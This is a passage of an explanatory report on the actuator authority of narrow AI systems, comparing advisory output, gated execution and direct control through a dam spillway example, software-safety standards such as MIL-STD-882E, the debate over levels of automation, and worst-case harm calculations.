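# Actuator Authority of Narrow AI Systems: Advice, Approval and Direct Control

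## What is actuator authority, and why might it limit harm?

Actuator authority is the power of a computer system's outputs to change things outside the computer. An actuator is whatever an output acts through, such as a valve, a brake, a pump, a trading order or a payment. A system's authority depends on which actuators its outputs can move, how far, how fast, and with whose consent. The same wrong answer can do much more damage if it controls a motor than if it only appears on a screen.

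The matter is easiest to study in narrow AI systems, which are built for one bounded task, however well they perform it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that would replace people, likens such systems to ordinary software. A top chess program plays moves nobody could have predicted, but it only plays chess. The owner of a narrow system therefore knows in advance what kind of thing it will attempt, but not when it will go wrong or what will follow if it does.

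### One program, three arrangements

Suppose a dam has a steel gate across its spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past the dam. A program uses the reservoir level and the rain forecast to calculate how far the gate should open. Engineers can connect this program to the dam in three ways.

A narrow AI system's output can be advisory, meaning that it provides information or a recommendation that changes nothing until a person acts on it. For example, the system may display a figure on an operator's screen, which the operator can follow, adjust or ignore.

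In gated execution, the program writes the actual command for the gate motor and holds it until the operator confirms it. An independent check, such as a separate device that refuses any command outside a permitted range, can replace the operator's confirmation.

Under direct control, the command goes straight to the gate's motor without waiting for approval. People often call this arrangement supervised when an operator has a stop button, but the gate will open even if the operator has left the room. If the command needed the operator's approval, the gate would stay closed.

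The program is the same in all three cases, so if it misreads a faulty level sensor, it produces the same wrong figure in each.

Authority also varies within an arrangement. A program that drives the gate directly, but only as far as a steel stop on the gate's track allows, has less authority than one that can move the gate through its full range. The stop is an independent limit, which is a bound enforced by something that does not share the program's faults.

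Counting the things a system can do is a poor way to measure its authority. AI researchers use a quantity called empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the later state of its surroundings. This is roughly how many distinguishable futures the agent can choose between, measured in bits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the flaw in this measure with an agent that can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. The agent has two actions, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 2, or one bit. A program that sets the lamps in a dam's visitor centre to any of a thousand shades could reach about ten bits, though it plainly has less authority than the agent with the button.

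It can also be hard to say where the actuator ends. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) give the example of a chemical plant, where the AI's target could be described as a signal inside the computer, the electrical output of the controller, the movement of a valve, the flow through the valve, or the reaction downstream. Each description reveals different consequences, so they advise repeating the analysis for several of these descriptions. At the dam, an analysis that stops at the gate would identify the risk of damage to the gate but miss the risk to people living beside the river.

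### Authority is separate from competence and from generality

More capable systems often get more authority, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate them with an exercise much like the dam example. They keep the AI agent (a system that takes actions in software as well as answering), its model, its tools, its computer and the user's request the same, and vary only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic effect of generative AI in the United States. At one end, the user plans the work and the agent offers search terms and summaries. Further along, the agent plans and carries out the research and consults the user at intervals. They argue that a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and that a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple task.

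*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares AI systems to employees who can do a job alone but still need a signature first. Under its scheme, the company first assesses what a system can do, then separately decides what to allow it to do. Capability sets a ceiling on permission, so a simple pattern-recognition model may not rise above the lowest level. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't physically prevent a plant from wiring a poor predictor to a valve, and low competence with high authority is surely one of the more dangerous combinations.

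This also limits what people can learn from test scores. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score for the spillway program would show that its figures are usually good, but not whether they reach the motor.

Generality, the breadth of tasks a system can take on, is a separate matter again. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use the phrase "directness of impact" for the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. They observe that many factory robots work with great independence and yet affect only the product in front of them. So independence does not imply reach either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy and causal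 impact as two dimensions for much the same reason. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The profile of a single underlying model, they add, may vary hugely with the setting and the tools its developers attach to it. (Formal scales that grade these differences exist, and engineers had them long before AI agents.)

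### Worst-case harm and expected harm

The claim that advice is safer than control could mean that it has lower expected harm or lower worst-case harm. Suppose each possible outcome *i* of an arrangement has probability *pᵢ* and does harm *hᵢ*. The expected harm is the sum of *pᵢhᵢ* over all outcomes, which is the average harm over many floods and years. The worst-case harm is the largest *hᵢ*, however small its probability.

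Actuator authority mainly affects which outcomes are possible, while competence mainly affects how likely they are. A better forecasting model makes bad outcomes rarer, which lowers the expected harm but leaves the worst case unchanged. Limiting how far the gate can open rules out the largest accidental releases, but it might raise the expected harm if it also prevented a release that a real flood required.

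Williams and Yampolskiy propose estimating the most harm a component could do by imagining that a human adversary has taken it over and is trying to cause as much damage as possible. Real accidents will almost always fall well below this maximum, since most failures involve no malice. Of the 92 incidents they found in a public database of AI failures, 8 had some degree of malicious intent. They acknowledge that the maximum is uncertain. It depends on how many other safeguards the analyst trusts. For a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant, one analyst might put the maximum at a lost day of production, expecting the backup cooling to work. Another might assume that the backup fails too and the core is lost, and a third might assume that the containment also fails and millions of people are harmed. Any estimate of the worst case for a narrow system depends on a similar assumption,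 which is usually unstated.

A good safety record is weak evidence about the largest action a system can take. Ten years of spillway recommendations without an incident are decent evidence about the average year, but almost no evidence about the largest release that the wiring allows.

### The claim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The best-known statement that limited authority limits harm is two sentences in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in which Amodei and colleagues set out research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. They define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and name three trends that could amplify these problems: the growth of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex agents and environments, and increasing autonomy. On autonomy, they write that systems that simply output a recommendation, such as speech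 systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", while systems that directly control the world, such as machines running industrial processes, can cause harm "in a way that humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee".

The claim is carefully worded, but the paper supports it only with examples. It has two parts, one about how much harm is possible and one about whether people can intervene. The examples give it limited support, because a speech system and an industrial controller differ as much in what they affect as in their authority. A mistranscribed sentence would usually do little harm, however much authority the system had. A fair comparison keeps the task the same and varies only the authority, as the dam example does.

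The main reason to expect the claim to hold for a fixed task is that a person between the system and its effects can refuse an output before it causes harm. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, timely intervention depends on the delay between output and effect, how visible the system's state is, how attentive the operators are, and whether they can correct a fault once they find it. When a system only gives advice, the operator can take as long as they like before acting on it. Automated stock trading has almost no delay, so a market can go from apparently normal to catastrophe before anyone notices. Reversibility matters too. Zheng and colleagues classify a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible, since the repository keeps the earlier version, and control commands to a chemical process as irreversible. Releasing water from a dam is also irreversible.

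Williams and Yampolskiy also state the idea in a stronger form, that with current technology the harm AI does "is limited to power that we put directly in their control". That seems too strong, because their own list of the routes by which an AI's output takes effect includes informing humans who then decide. A person who acts on a wrong figure from an AI can do as much harm as an AI that acts on it directly.

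Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, test the 2016 paper's categories against real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car under automated control killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. In the 2016 crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, the driver could have overridden the car's Autopilot but did nothing. Both cars were under direct automated control, and in both a human could have intervened but didn't, which fits the second half of the claim. But US accident investigators put much of the blame on people and organisations. They cited Uber's "inadequate safety culture", in which managers could review their operators' behaviour but rarely did, and over-reliance on automation in the Tesla case. A careless organisation can make an approval step ineffective in the same way.

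The advisory case is IBM's Watson, which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years developing as a treatment adviser. The project closed without any physician trusting the tool enough to use it on patients. The loss was money, which fits the claim that limited authority limits harm. The case supports that claim only weakly, though, because the doctors were protected by their distrust of the tool. Wrong advice from a tool they trusted could have harmed patients.

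### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the gravest risks come from systems that have all three to a high degree, and he would not build such systems for now. He would instead build what he calls Tool AI, meaning AI that stays a controllable instrument for human use.

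*Engineering the future*, the web edition of Keep The Future Human's chapter on Tool AI, sorts systems by how many of these properties they have: autonomy, generality and capability. The least problematic systems have one. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is capable but narrow. Systems with two have wider uses but carry more risk, and "will require major efforts to manage". Aguirre notes that tools are not necessarily safe, giving the chainsaw as an example.

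Under this scheme, the spillway program changes class when engineers wire it to the gate, even though the model stays the same. As a very good adviser it has only competence, and it gains autonomy once it controls the gate. But the scheme is coarser than actuator authority. It classes both the bidding bot and the gate controller as autonomous, although the first can lose its owner some money and the second can flood a valley.

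Aguirre's demand for guarantees partly closes that gap. The more autonomous a system is, the more he wants guarantees that limit its scope of action. A guarantee, in his sense, gives the probability of some event and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for example the mean time between failures. For the dam, the guarantee might be a probability that the gate ever opens past a certain point, and the reason might be the steel stop or a mathematical proof about a piece of software. Aguirre says such proofs are feasible today for quite short programs and simple properties, and a rule that compares each command with a fixed maximum needs only a very short program. Proving anything similar about the forecasting model would be far harder, but the guarantee doesn't require it when the rule is in place.

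His licensing scheme mostly ties scrutiny to general capability, but in a footnote he says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This exception fits poorly with the idea that authority is what counts, because the system would control no actuators and the danger would come from what a reader could do with its answers.

### Why cases from ordinary software count

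Many of the best-documented accidents in which a computer's output moved something it should not have moved involve conventional software, which follows instructions written by programmers and does not learn from data. These accidents are still relevant to narrow AI because a system's authority depends on what its output is connected to, not on how the output was produced. A given voltage opens a valve equally far whether a neural network or hand-written code set the voltage.

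Williams and Yampolskiy recount a case from control engineering that falls somewhere between the two kinds of system. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers introduced adaptive controllers, which estimate the unknown coefficients of a model of the plant while running it. Some worked properly for a long time, began to oscillate violently, and then settled again. During the calm periods, the incoming signal varied too little to determine the coefficients, so the estimates drifted until the controller could no longer keep the plant stable. The oscillation then made the signal vary enough to correct the estimates. Designers could not predict this "bursting" because it appeared only when the controller was driving the real plant. If the estimates had only been displayed to an operator, the same drift would have produced strange numbers but would not have made the plant oscillate.

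Accident records from conventional software cannot be used to estimate how often a learned system will produce a wrong command. Image classifiers that do well on test data can fail when someone alters a single pixel, and training a system in a noisy environment can leave catastrophic failures that appear only after deployment. The records are still good evidence of how far the effects of a wrong command spread once it reaches the actuator, and of how many seconds people nearby had to stop it.

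## How do standards grade the authority of software?

Engineers were grading the authority of computers long before anyone considered using a neural network to control a valve. Some of their scales are based on who makes the decision, and others on how serious the consequences could be if the software is wrong, so the same program can rank near the bottom of one scale and at the top of another.

Suppose the spillway program from the last section has only a screen. As a flood arrives, it displays an instruction to open the gate by two metres immediately. Water will run over the top of the dam within minutes if nobody does so. The output is still advisory, however urgent it is, because the gate doesn't move until the operator works the control.

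### Ten levels of deciding

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous undersea robots were not yet feasible, so Sheridan and Verplank favoured adding modest computer help and leaving the planning to people. Their scale has ten levels, each a different way to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The last column of the table matches each level to the arrangements this report compares.

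| Level | Division of the decision | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides everything and hands the computer a finished decision to carry out | No advice |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Advisory |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | Advisory |
| 4 | The computer selects one action, which the person may or may not take | Advisory |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Gated execution |
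| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Direct control, with a veto |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | Direct control |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | Direct control |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | Direct control |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | Direct control |

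The important step for actuator authority is between levels 5 and 6, where gated execution gives way to direct control. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same power to move the gate and differ only in what the person hears afterwards, which affects how soon someone notices a mistake.

Even at level 1, the computer drives the mechanical arm, because every command to a remote vehicle passes through a computer. The scale therefore grades who chooses the action and leaves out what the action can do. A program that waters a lawn without telling anyone is at level 9, three levels above a program that opens a dam unless someone objects.

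The urgent display is at level 4. It selects one action, and the operator is free to ignore it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses a shorter version of the same idea in its framework for classifying AI systems, which has four levels of action autonomy. A system with no action autonomy, such as the urgent display, cannot act on its own output. One with low autonomy acts if a person agrees, one with medium autonomy acts unless a person vetoes, and one with high autonomy acts without human involvement. In order, these correspond to advice, level 5, level 6 and the levels above 6.

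### Four functions instead of one

A single number is awkward for a system that does several jobs. The spillway program reads sensors, forecasts the water level, picks a gate opening and might or might not move the gate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore grade four functions separately:

- information acquisition, which is sensing and recording
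- information analysis, which includes predicting
- decision selection, which is choosing among actions
- action implementation, which is carrying out the choice

Each function can be automated at any level from low to high. The 1978 levels mostly describe decision selection, and the 2000 paper reworded them slightly, so that at level 6 the person has a restricted time to veto.

Under this model, the urgent display gets a separate rating for each of four functions instead of a single grade. It rates high on acquisition and analysis, around the middle on decision selection, and at the lowest level on action implementation. Wiring the program to the gate's motor would change only the rating for action implementation. Actuator authority depends mostly on that function, and this model is the only scale discussed here that rates it separately.

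The model is meant to help designers choose what to automate. They first judge a proposed level of automation by its effects on the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people involved. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how severe the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Severity isn't part of the grade itself, and different designers may weigh it differently.

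### The US military's control categories

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, includes severity in the grade. In a conference presentation on the standard's software part, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Smith (2012) traces that part to a 2010 Pentagon handbook and a 2008 NATO publication on computing systems for munitions.

Safety engineers usually grade a risk by combining how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. For a relay, they can estimate the likelihood by counting how often similar relays have failed. But software is usually written for one application, so it has no comparable history, and the standard rules out estimating its reliability in the same way as that of hardware. Engineers instead combine the severity of the accident with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware.

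They record that control as one of five software control categories, with 1 as the greatest.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention to prevent an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; *or* displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action |
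| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete; *or* produces information for critical decisions. Either way, redundant and independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Produces safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information |

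The urgent display is in category 2, alongside software that moves the hardware, because according to the standard, if either fails or is late, the accident happens or nothing prevents it. A blank screen during a flood is as dangerous to the people downstream as a motor that doesn't turn. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) labels the two halves of the category 2a, for control, and 2b, for urgent display.

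(A note in the standard's entry for the urgent display says that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs to respond. Read literally, the operator has no time to spare and perhaps too little. It may be a slip for the reverse.)

Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to get a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5. A Catastrophic accident could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. A Critical accident could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, cause significant but reversible environmental damage, or lose between $1 million and $10 million. A Marginal accident could cause someone to miss days of work or lead to a loss of at least $100,000. Negligible accidents fall below those thresholds.

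| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how thoroughly the developer must examine the software. If the developer does not complete this examination, the software's contribution to the system's risk is recorded at the level in the last column.

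| Index | Required work | Recorded risk if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that it has no bearing on safety | Not applicable |

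An overtopped dam could kill people, so the urgent display gets an index of 1. Software that drove the gate directly, with nobody able to intervene, would get the same index and the same examination, including of its code. Their indexes would differ only if the worst accident were Critical, and then by one step.

Other advisory versions of the spillway program would be graded as less critical. If the operator also had a separate water gauge, a second forecast and enough time to compare them, the program could qualify for category 3 and an index of 2. If it only logged water levels for planning next month's releases, it would be in category 4, with an index of 3. Advisory versions of the program can therefore receive three of the five indices, even with the same dam and the same worst accident. Under this standard, the grade depends more on how urgent the advice is and whether there is a second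 source than on whether the output appears on a screen.

The standard is inconsistent about category 4, the bottom of that range. The category is for "safety-related" information, which the standard defines as applying only where the accident would be Marginal or Negligible, yet the matrix has an entry for category 4 with a Catastrophic accident. Either the definition is too narrow or that cell should always be empty. In practice, engineers presumably read "safety-related" loosely.

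### What an approval step earns

Gated execution meets the first requirement of category 3, that a person or device must complete the command. But approval alone isn't enough to qualify, because the category also requires redundant, independent mechanisms for every hazardous condition. Tran and colleagues consider two controllers independent if they get their data from different sources, decide and act separately, come from separate development efforts, operate separately and fail separately.

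A dam operator who approves a gate command after looking at the same faulty level reading as the program fails the first of these conditions, because one bad sensor misleads both. The standard's logic would put such a system in category 2 at best, if the operator has time to catch the error, and otherwise in category 1.

Tran and colleagues found that neither the standard nor its handbooks explain how to work out a function's category, so they propose a method. The analyst starts by assuming category 1 and breaks the function into smaller ones, each of which inherits its parent's category. A smaller function moves to a less demanding category only if its design matches that category's description. Software shared by several functions takes the category of the one with the most control. Anyone who claims that the software has little authority must therefore prove it, which seems right. Tran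 and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car's brake-assist system but don't test whether different analysts using it reach the same answer.

The work done for each category also depends on the contract and on decisions to accept risk. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for Pentagon buyers and their suppliers, warns that a safety programme will probably fall short if the contract doesn't list the required tasks. Buyer and developer may also agree to tailor the tasks. A programme manager who doesn't want to pay for the most rigorous examination can instead prepare a formal acceptance of a High risk, though a representative of the system's users must concur. The index therefore sets what the developer should examine, but a system can enter service without that examination if the risk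 is formally accepted.

The matrix is good at sorting software by how much checking it deserves, but it can't rank the worst outcomes, because the top severity category, Catastrophic, covers everything from one death or $10 million in losses upward. A gate that could drown a single angler and a gate that could drown a town get the same index if they have the same control category.

### Is there a successor, or a version for AI?

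The 2012 definition of software covers computer data as well as instructions, so it includes a neural network's learned weights. The categories also apply easily to neural networks, because they depend only on what the software controls. The required work suits neural networks less well, because an index of 1 calls for analysis of the code, and a network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which comes mostly from the weights.

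A replacement for MIL-STD-882E has been slow to arrive. In 2022 Tran and colleagues reported that revision F was in development. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a slide presentation from the Pentagon's engineering office, describes a joint working group chartered in September 2021. The group could recommend adopting a standard from outside government, cancelling 882E, or revising it. A technical team had found 62 gaps in the existing text. Revision F would go ahead if the group recommended it and a standards council approved, and the office expected revision G to follow. The specialist groups taking part included the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office.

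In September 2023, the department issued an amendment called Change 1 to support a plan to reduce harm to civilians. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on a reference site about defence procurement, reports that the standard now requires programmes to assess hazards connected with autonomy, artificial intelligence, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons. This brings AI explicitly into scope but doesn't add a new way of grading hazards. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety instruction dated 1 May, still cites 882E, so revision F had apparently not replaced it by then. ExxonMobil's scheme of permissions for AI systems is closer to AI-specific grading, but it is one company's proposal.

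### Medical software, and the display on every scale

Medical regulators also grade software by combining two factors. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, uses the significance of the software's information and the patient's condition. Neither factor measures control over hardware. The information may be used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or only to inform it. The patient's condition may be critical, serious or non-serious. Software that treats or diagnoses patients in a critical condition gets the highest category.

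Treating and diagnosing, in the forum's sense, include providing information on which someone will take immediate or near-term action. The medical counterpart of the urgent display might be a program that reads brain scans and tells a stroke team to start treatment now. It moves nothing, and it belongs in the top category. (How laws use such distinctions to decide which software needs approval is a separate question.)

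| Scale | What it grades | Where the urgent display falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who chooses the action | Level 4 of 10 |
| OECD | Whether the system acts, and with whose consent | Lowest of 4 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Automation of four functions | High on sensing and analysis, middling on decision, lowest on action |
| *MIL-STD-882E* | Control over hazards, crossed with severity | Category 2 of 5, index 1 |
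| IMDRF | Significance of information, crossed with the patient's condition | Highest, for its medical counterpart |

The scales that rate the display low in authority are based only on who makes or executes the choice. Those that rate it near the top are also based on the consequences if the display is wrong and how long anyone has to discover the error. Someone who calls a system "only advisory" is usually relying on the first kind of scale, perhaps without knowing that the second exists.

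### The dispute over levels of automation

In 2012, the same year that the Pentagon issued its five control categories, its advisory Defense Science Board published a report on autonomy recommending that the department abandon the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. The board argued that a single level misdescribes a whole vehicle because a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can have its own division of work between person and computer, which may change from minute to minute. It also found that attempts to use levels as a plan for developing new systems had been unproductive. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) quote the report at length and agree with it in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*.

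Bradshaw and colleagues add that "autonomy" mixes self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, with self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA let the early Mars rovers do less by themselves than they could, because a mistake would have been so serious. The rovers were fairly self-sufficient but not very self-directed, and no single point on a ladder describes that combination. This distinction resembles the one between competence and authority. People trust a machine too much when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, and they underuse it when they give it less.

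Their deeper complaint is that levels obscure interdependence. Automating one part of the work changes the rest, but levels encourage designers to treat work as a fixed quantity that they can move step by step from the person to the machine. If the spillway program starts preparing the gate commands, the operator has to check them, and may stop following the river closely enough to do it well. The program in turn depends on the operator to know that there are campers on the bank. Describing the change as a move from level 4 to level 5 leaves all of this out. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that most approaches to human-machine cooperation share this flaw because they use levels of autonomy both to measure the machine and to allocate tasks.

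Some practitioners have tried levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a report by a US aviation working group on airlines that had written rigid levels into their policies. Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways that don't fit a single order from low to high automation. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present had found levels of automation useful, and nobody had.

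David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop a later set of levels, defends the approach. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that experiments have given inconsistent results and that existing models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. But he thinks the levels are handy, that designers have nothing better, and that finer-grained versions would predict more. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that researchers have had 65 years to show that the idea works, and that lacking a replacement is no reason to keep a theory the evidence doesn't support.

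Christopher Wickens, one of the three who proposed the four-function model, has a stronger reply because it relies on data. In 2014 he and a team led by Linda Onnasch pooled 18 experiments on degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned properly, but when it failed they performed worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. If that is right, levels do predict something important. The urgent display has already crossed from analysis to selection, though it controls no actuator. Wickens does not treat the conventional view of levels as settled, either. His section of *Human automation interaction research* (2013), a joint article, picked out findings that go against it.

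Jamieson and Skraaning dispute how widely the pooled result applies. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students, so they analyzed those four separately and added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if results always improve with more automation, −1 if they always worsen, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. For routine performance of the main task, the five values were −0.816, 0, 0, +1 and 0. In the nuclear study, operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, the opposite of what one would expect from the pooled result.

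This shows that nobody should apply the student results to a control room without checking. It is weaker evidence that levels have no effect there, because a zero in this analysis means that a study found no statistically reliable difference, and small studies often miss real ones. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method, which they borrowed from the paper they criticise, and accept that levels may predict performance in simple work environments.

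Much of the dispute does not apply to *MIL-STD-882E*, which uses its categories to set how thoroughly a piece of software is examined. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels can predict how well people will perform, and the Defense Science Board doubted their use as a plan for development, but the standard uses its categories for neither purpose. Engineers also assign the categories function by function, which meets the board's complaint about grading a whole vehicle at once. The point about interdependence still applies, because whether an operator counts as an independent safety mechanism depends on what else the operator is doing and which instruments they rely on. An analyst can't determine that from the software's design.

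Grading a whole vehicle can also hide a powerful actuator. The levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE run from no automation to full automation. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 edition excludes automatic emergency braking. A car graded as having no automation may therefore contain a computer that can apply the brakes without the driver's approval.

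## What sets the worst case under advice, approval and direct control?

The scales in the last section sort systems into grades, but a grade does not show how bad the worst accident could be. An engineer can work that out for a particular system from the commands that its actuator accepts. Let *U* be the set of those commands and *h(u)* the harm that follows from command *u*. At the dam, *U* might be every gate opening from zero to 6 m.

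The harm also depends on circumstances, since opening the gate fully does more damage if the river is already high or people are camping on the bank. So *h(u)* is the harm in the worst circumstances in which command *u* could arrive. *U* includes leaving the gate where it is, because a gate that stays shut during a flood can also do harm.

Under direct control, the worst case is the maximum of *h(u)* over all of *U*, provided there is any chance that the program issues the worst command.

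Under approval, or gated execution, the worst case is the most harm that any command in a set *A* could cause. *A* contains only the commands that the reviewer has some chance of approving, which can include harmful commands that look reasonable. No operator would approve opening the gate fully in a drought, so that command is outside *A*. But the same operator might approve a full opening during a storm if the forecast on the screen looked bad enough.

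When the program only gives advice, the relevant set contains whatever the operator might do after reading the output. This set mostly overlaps with *A*, but it can also include commands the program never proposed, because an operator who types the figure by hand can enter 6 m instead of 0.6 m. The worst case under advice therefore isn't necessarily smaller than under approval.

An independent limit changes *U* itself. A steel stop at 2 m prevents the gate from opening any further, whether the command comes from the program, a careless reviewer or a typing error. The stop lowers the worst case only if the worst harm comes from opening the gate too far rather than from failing to release a large flood.

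Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT thesis on the Pentagon's way of rating risks, illustrate the difference between likelihood and severity with a path along a cliff. A guard rail makes a fall less likely, but a hiker who gets past it falls just as far. A net below the path makes the fall itself less harmful. A reviewer is like the rail. (Their scoring method partly loses this distinction, because it averages the severity left by each safeguard. A rail that leaves falls catastrophic and a net that makes them negligible would average out, after rounding, to "critical", which describes neither a hiker whom the net catches nor one who misses it.)

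### What repeated requests do to a small error rate

Suppose the program sometimes asks for a full opening when it shouldn't, and the reviewer approves 1% of these requests. The expected harm from them is then a hundredth of what it would be under direct control, but the worst case is still a full opening.

The 1% also adds up. If the reviewer approves each wrong request with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, this is about 10% after ten requests and about 63% after 100. To keep it down to 1% over 100 requests, the reviewer could approve only about one wrong request in 10,000. (The 1% is invented. How often real reviewers make this mistake is a separate question.)

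Steel stops can break, so strictly a stop, like a reviewer, doesn't remove any command from *U*, and the two differ only in how often they fail. The practical answer is to choose a probability below which an outcome no longer counts as part of the worst case. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) provides figures that show how much this choice matters. A fault tree is a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate failures into the probability of an accident. Smith assumes that the software always fails, so any remaining protection has to come from something else.

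| What stands between the failed software and the accident | Probability of the accident |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| An operator who must act without the software's warning | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent hardware safeguards | 1 in 100 million |

A cut-off of one in a million excludes the accident if the two hardware safeguards are in place, but not if prevention depends on the operator. Smith assumes that an operator errs once in 1,000 times and a piece of hardware once in 10,000, so the table illustrates the method and is not evidence about real operators. The table also shows a weakness in the Pentagon's control categories, because Smith places both the operator and the pair of hardware safeguards in category 2, although their assumed probabilities of failure differ by a factor of 100,000.

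### The dam in numbers

The figures in this dam example are invented. The gate can open to 6 m and moves at 0.1 m a minute. The river floods the bank once the opening exceeds 2 m. The program misreads the level sensor and commands a full opening on a day when the gate should stay shut.

| Arrangement | What happens | Largest opening | Flood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control, nobody watching | The gate opens for 60 minutes | 6 m | Yes |
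| Direct control, with a watcher | The watcher stops the gate at minute 15 | 1.5 m | No |
| Direct control, with a fixed stop | The gate hits the stop at minute 20 | 2 m | No |
| Gated execution, reviewer refuses | The gate doesn't move | 0 m | No |
| Gated execution, reviewer approves | The gate opens for 60 minutes | 6 m | Yes |
| Advice, operator follows it | The gate opens for 60 minutes | 6 m | Yes |

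The watcher does better than the stop in this table, but the 1.5 m isn't a worst case because it depends on someone being there and noticing. If the watcher is away until minute 30, the gate is already 3 m open.

The opening at time *t* is the smaller of the gate's range and its speed multiplied by *t*, so range, rate and duration all affect the result. Suppose the owner fits a motor that is five times faster. The gate now passes 2 m after four minutes and is fully open after 12, and the watcher who arrives at minute 15 finds nothing left to stop. The steel stop still holds the gate to 2 m. (A sensible engineer would put it somewhat lower, to leave a margin.)

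Duration also matters when each command is small. If a rule lets the program raise the gate by at most 0.1 m per command, 60 commands at that limit open the gate completely. The maximum of *h(u)* over single commands doesn't include this cumulative effect, so the analysis has to cover sequences.

### Reachable sets

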